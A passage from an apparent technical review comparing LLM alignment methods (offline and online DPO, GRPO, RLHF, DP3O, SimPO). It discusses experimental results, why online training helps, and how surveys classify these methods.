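Training on fresh answers instead of stored ones raised DPO's scores by 12 to 30 points. Online DPO and GRPO differed by at most 8 points, and on Arena-Hard the judges disagreed about which was better. On competition mathematics, with rewards for correct answers, the pattern was the same but the gaps were smaller. Offline DPO solved 53.7 per cent of the problems in a standard test set, while online DPO and GRPO both solved between 58 and 59 per cent. Updating the model that writes the answers only every 100 steps gave 58.9 per cent, so the answers need not be perfectly fresh.

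#### The quality of the estimate

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026) has the set-up closest to Zhang and Ranganath's. It uses Pythia-2.8B and the Anthropic data, with the same known reward model labelling the pairs and scoring the results. It compares ordinary DPO with three rounds of the iterative version described earlier.

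The paper attributes part of the gap between the two to the preference model. An explicit model estimated the true probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and it more often identified the best and worst of several new answers. To use this advantage without new answers, the paper proposes DP3O, which trains on stored pairs with softer labels. DP3O sets the chosen answer's probability of winning to α + (1 − α)p̂, rather than to 1 as in DPO. Here p̂ is the explicit model's estimate, and α is the weight on the original label.

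| Method | Win rate, clean labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6 | 66.0 | 52.1 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7 | 71.4 | 54.2 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 84.3 | 67.2 | 16.8 | 2.67 |

With clean labels, better preference estimates alone closed most of the gap in win rate over the starting model. Against the dataset's chosen answers, however, iterative DPO kept a larger lead, with a win rate of 61.1 per cent, compared with 53.2 for DP3O and 47.9 for DPO. The explicit model's advantage also depends on the favourable assumption that true preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, as they did in these tests.

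The last column of win rates shows that the preference estimate can matter a lot. With 45 per cent of the labels flipped, iterative DPO made the model far worse than it was before training. Its win rate was 24.4 per cent after the first round and fell in each later round, as the faulty preference model kept choosing the pairs. Zhang and Ranganath's imperfect estimates were both right on more than 80 per cent of pairs, so their experiment could not have revealed this kind of failure.

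#### Results that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, in about 240 training runs with shared code and data. The models trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts, while SFT used the dataset's worked solutions. SGRPO is a version of GRPO, used here without a KL penalty.

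| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | not tested |

Online reinforcement learning led DPO by 9 points on the smaller model, but the order of the methods tested at both sizes reversed on the 7-billion-parameter model. Li attributes the reversal to scale and not to the small adapters used to train the larger model, since adapters made little difference at 3 billion parameters.

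Much of the reversal is due to formatting, though. The test counts an answer as correct only if it has the required format. Li reports that, at 7 billion parameters, a more lenient count would lower SimPO's score by 4.9 points to 80.9 per cent and raise SFT's by 3.9 points to 80.3 per cent.

Changing DPO's loss brought little benefit. Li trained 20 versions of DPO five times each, and none was significantly better than the original after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO, which adds SFT to a preference loss, came closest, scoring 4.1 points higher than the original. On a harder mathematics benchmark, accuracy differed by only 0.54 points across five methods, and SGRPO fell from first place to fourth.

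These are modest tests of preference learning, because the largest models in the studies by Lanchantin and colleagues and by Li have 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, respectively, and mathematical correctness is a much simpler standard than human opinion. Still, with clean labels or rule-based rewards, fixed-data DPO trailed the best online method in most of these direct comparisons. An exception was Li's smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on which DPO scored 34.0 per cent and SGRPO 32.5.

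### Checking an answer and writing one

Online training adds no human labels, so it is not obvious why it should help. The reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and its scores for new answers add no information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO end with the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions and optimisation is exact. With a reference model, the proof also needs the language model to be able to represent the optimum. Shi and colleagues' later analysis, described above, reaches a similar conclusion.

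Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction with Pythia models on summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO in both conditions, with the same settings and number of steps. For the online condition, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked 25 fresh summaries of each post, and they ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. GPT-4o preferred the online models, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the amount of training data changed.

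They considered several explanations:

- Online training might regularise the model better. But both conditions used the same regulariser.
- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the win rate.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But online training still improved a DPO model when all the original summaries came from one source.
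- Reward models might generalise better to new answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar data, which itself needs explaining.

#### The argument

Swamy and colleagues propose that online training helps when checking an answer is easier than producing one. In their maze example, a model that judges routes only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that produces routes has to know which way to turn at every junction.

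The same difference appears in the mathematics of language models. A reward model scores a finished text. A language model chooses one token at a time, so its score for the next token a after a partial text s has to reflect every way the text might continue:

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp( r(y) ), summed over all complete texts y that begin with s and a.

(This version leaves out the reference model.) Even if r is simple, Q can be complicated. DPO expresses the reward through the language model's token probabilities, so it has to learn Q directly from the comparisons. RLHF first learns r from the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to work out the rest. In effect, RLHF searches only among language models that are optimal for some simple reward, which is easier with limited data.

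If the argument is right, the gap should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They also replaced human-like preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words match those of a human-written one. A judge would need to know the human summary to apply this standard, and could then copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

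#### How strong is the evidence?

Other explanations also fit the results of both tests. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover a larger share of them, and theories based on coverage also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the human summary can't score new answers well, so any method that relies on its scores would do poorly, whatever the reason for the usual advantage.

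In Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes through a network, described in the previous section, DPO's implicit reward learned to recognise correct routes almost perfectly, although the same model could not write one. This complicates the argument further, because it means that learning to check through a language model's probabilities does not always require learning to write. But the gap between the model's checking and its writing also fits part of the argument. Reinforcement learning would not have helped that model, because it cannot learn from correct answers that the model never samples.

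*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* offers a related explanation that does not involve difficulty. In a test with randomly flipped labels, the implicit reward, which has separate weights for every token, could memorise all the labels, but the explicit reward could not. The explicit reward may therefore be more accurate because it is less able to fit noise.

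### Two missing columns

Zhang and Ranganath's table cannot explain some of the largest differences in these experiments, because the methods being compared have identical entries. It has no column for how easily an optimiser can reach the target or for where the training answers come from.

Ease of optimisation can strongly affect results. In the earlier test, dropping the anchor's reward left the target unchanged but shifted RLHF's win rate by 19 points on the Anthropic data at the smallest β. Li found even larger differences among three variants of GRPO. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO reached 58.0 per cent, while the other two scored 39.6 and 5.2 per cent after their first pass through the data.

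Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge the problem in their discussion. They rank RLHF first, DPO second and SFT third for theoretical properties, and reverse that order for ease of optimisation. They suggest this is why developers benefit from combining methods, and they recommend running reinforcement learning several times with different random seeds.

The source of the answers matters most for DPO. The table gives DPO's objective as KL(p ‖ p_θ), an average over pairs of answers, but doesn't specify who wrote the answers. All the versions of DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues trained have this same entry, although their scores differed by up to 30 points. The source matters because real datasets cover few of the possible answers.

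The two omissions also help explain why the experiments seem to conflict. Zhang and Ranganath compared DPO on stored answers with PPO on fresh ones, so RLHF had the better source of answers but the harder optimisation problem. Online DPO combines fresh answers with DPO's loss, which is easier to optimise. Its strong results suggest that the difficulty of optimising with PPO, rather than online training, held RLHF back in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment.

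### Another way to sort the methods

Raheja and Pochhi, two independent researchers, published a survey in January 2026 that sorts methods along three different axes:

- the preference model, which links rewards to choices
- the regularisation, which keeps the trained model near the reference model
- the data distribution, which is online, offline or a mixture.

They classify RLHF with PPO as Bradley-Terry, explicit KL and online, and DPO as Bradley-Terry, implicit KL and offline. Their scheme can include methods that Zhang and Ranganath's table omits, such as KTO, which learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of pairs. The table below shows how the two schemes separate some familiar methods.

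| Methods compared | Survey's axes | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Offline and online DPO | different data | no difference |
| RLHF and DPO | different regularisation and data | different objective and estimate of preferences |
| DPO and IPO | different preference model and regularisation | different target and loss |
| RLHF and GRPO | different regularisation | different target |

The three questions obscure two distinctions that the survey draws. Its third axis captures the factor that made the largest difference in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, and its second axis separates a penalty that acts on whatever the model writes from one that acts only through stored answers.

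The survey's axes do not identify a method's target distribution. RLHF and DPO have the same target distribution and GRPO has a different one, but their labels in the survey don't show this. The survey also puts RLHF and DPO under the same preference model, although RLHF fits a separate reward model and DPO uses the language model's own probabilities. Experiments on explicit and implicit rewards show that this difference affects accuracy. The survey's classification does not include SFT on preferred answers.

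Raheja and Pochhi call their axes orthogonal, meaning that one can choose a position on each independently. In DPO the axes interact, because the data determine which answers the implicit KL penalty can affect. Their survey also doesn't clearly separate the target from the loss. It presents the methods as cases of ΨPO, but it applies Ψ to the margin between two implicit rewards. In Azar and colleagues' original ΨPO, Ψ transforms the preference probabilities and so determines the target.

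The survey's practical advice rests on weak evidence. It recommends SimPO as the default for most developers, citing a score of 31.5 per cent on AlpacaEval compared with 25.1 for DPO and 28.4 for PPO. But it does not describe a common set-up for these results, and in Li's controlled runs SimPO was the worst preference method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the best on the 7-billion-parameter one. The survey also explains mode collapse inconsistently, attributing it to a KL penalty that is too strong in the introduction and to regularisation that is too weak in a later table. The exponential target supports the second explanation, because it concentrates on fewer answers as β falls.

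Like the three questions, the survey does not classify methods by ease of optimisation. It describes PPO as "flexible, unstable", but only in a column of remarks beside the classification.
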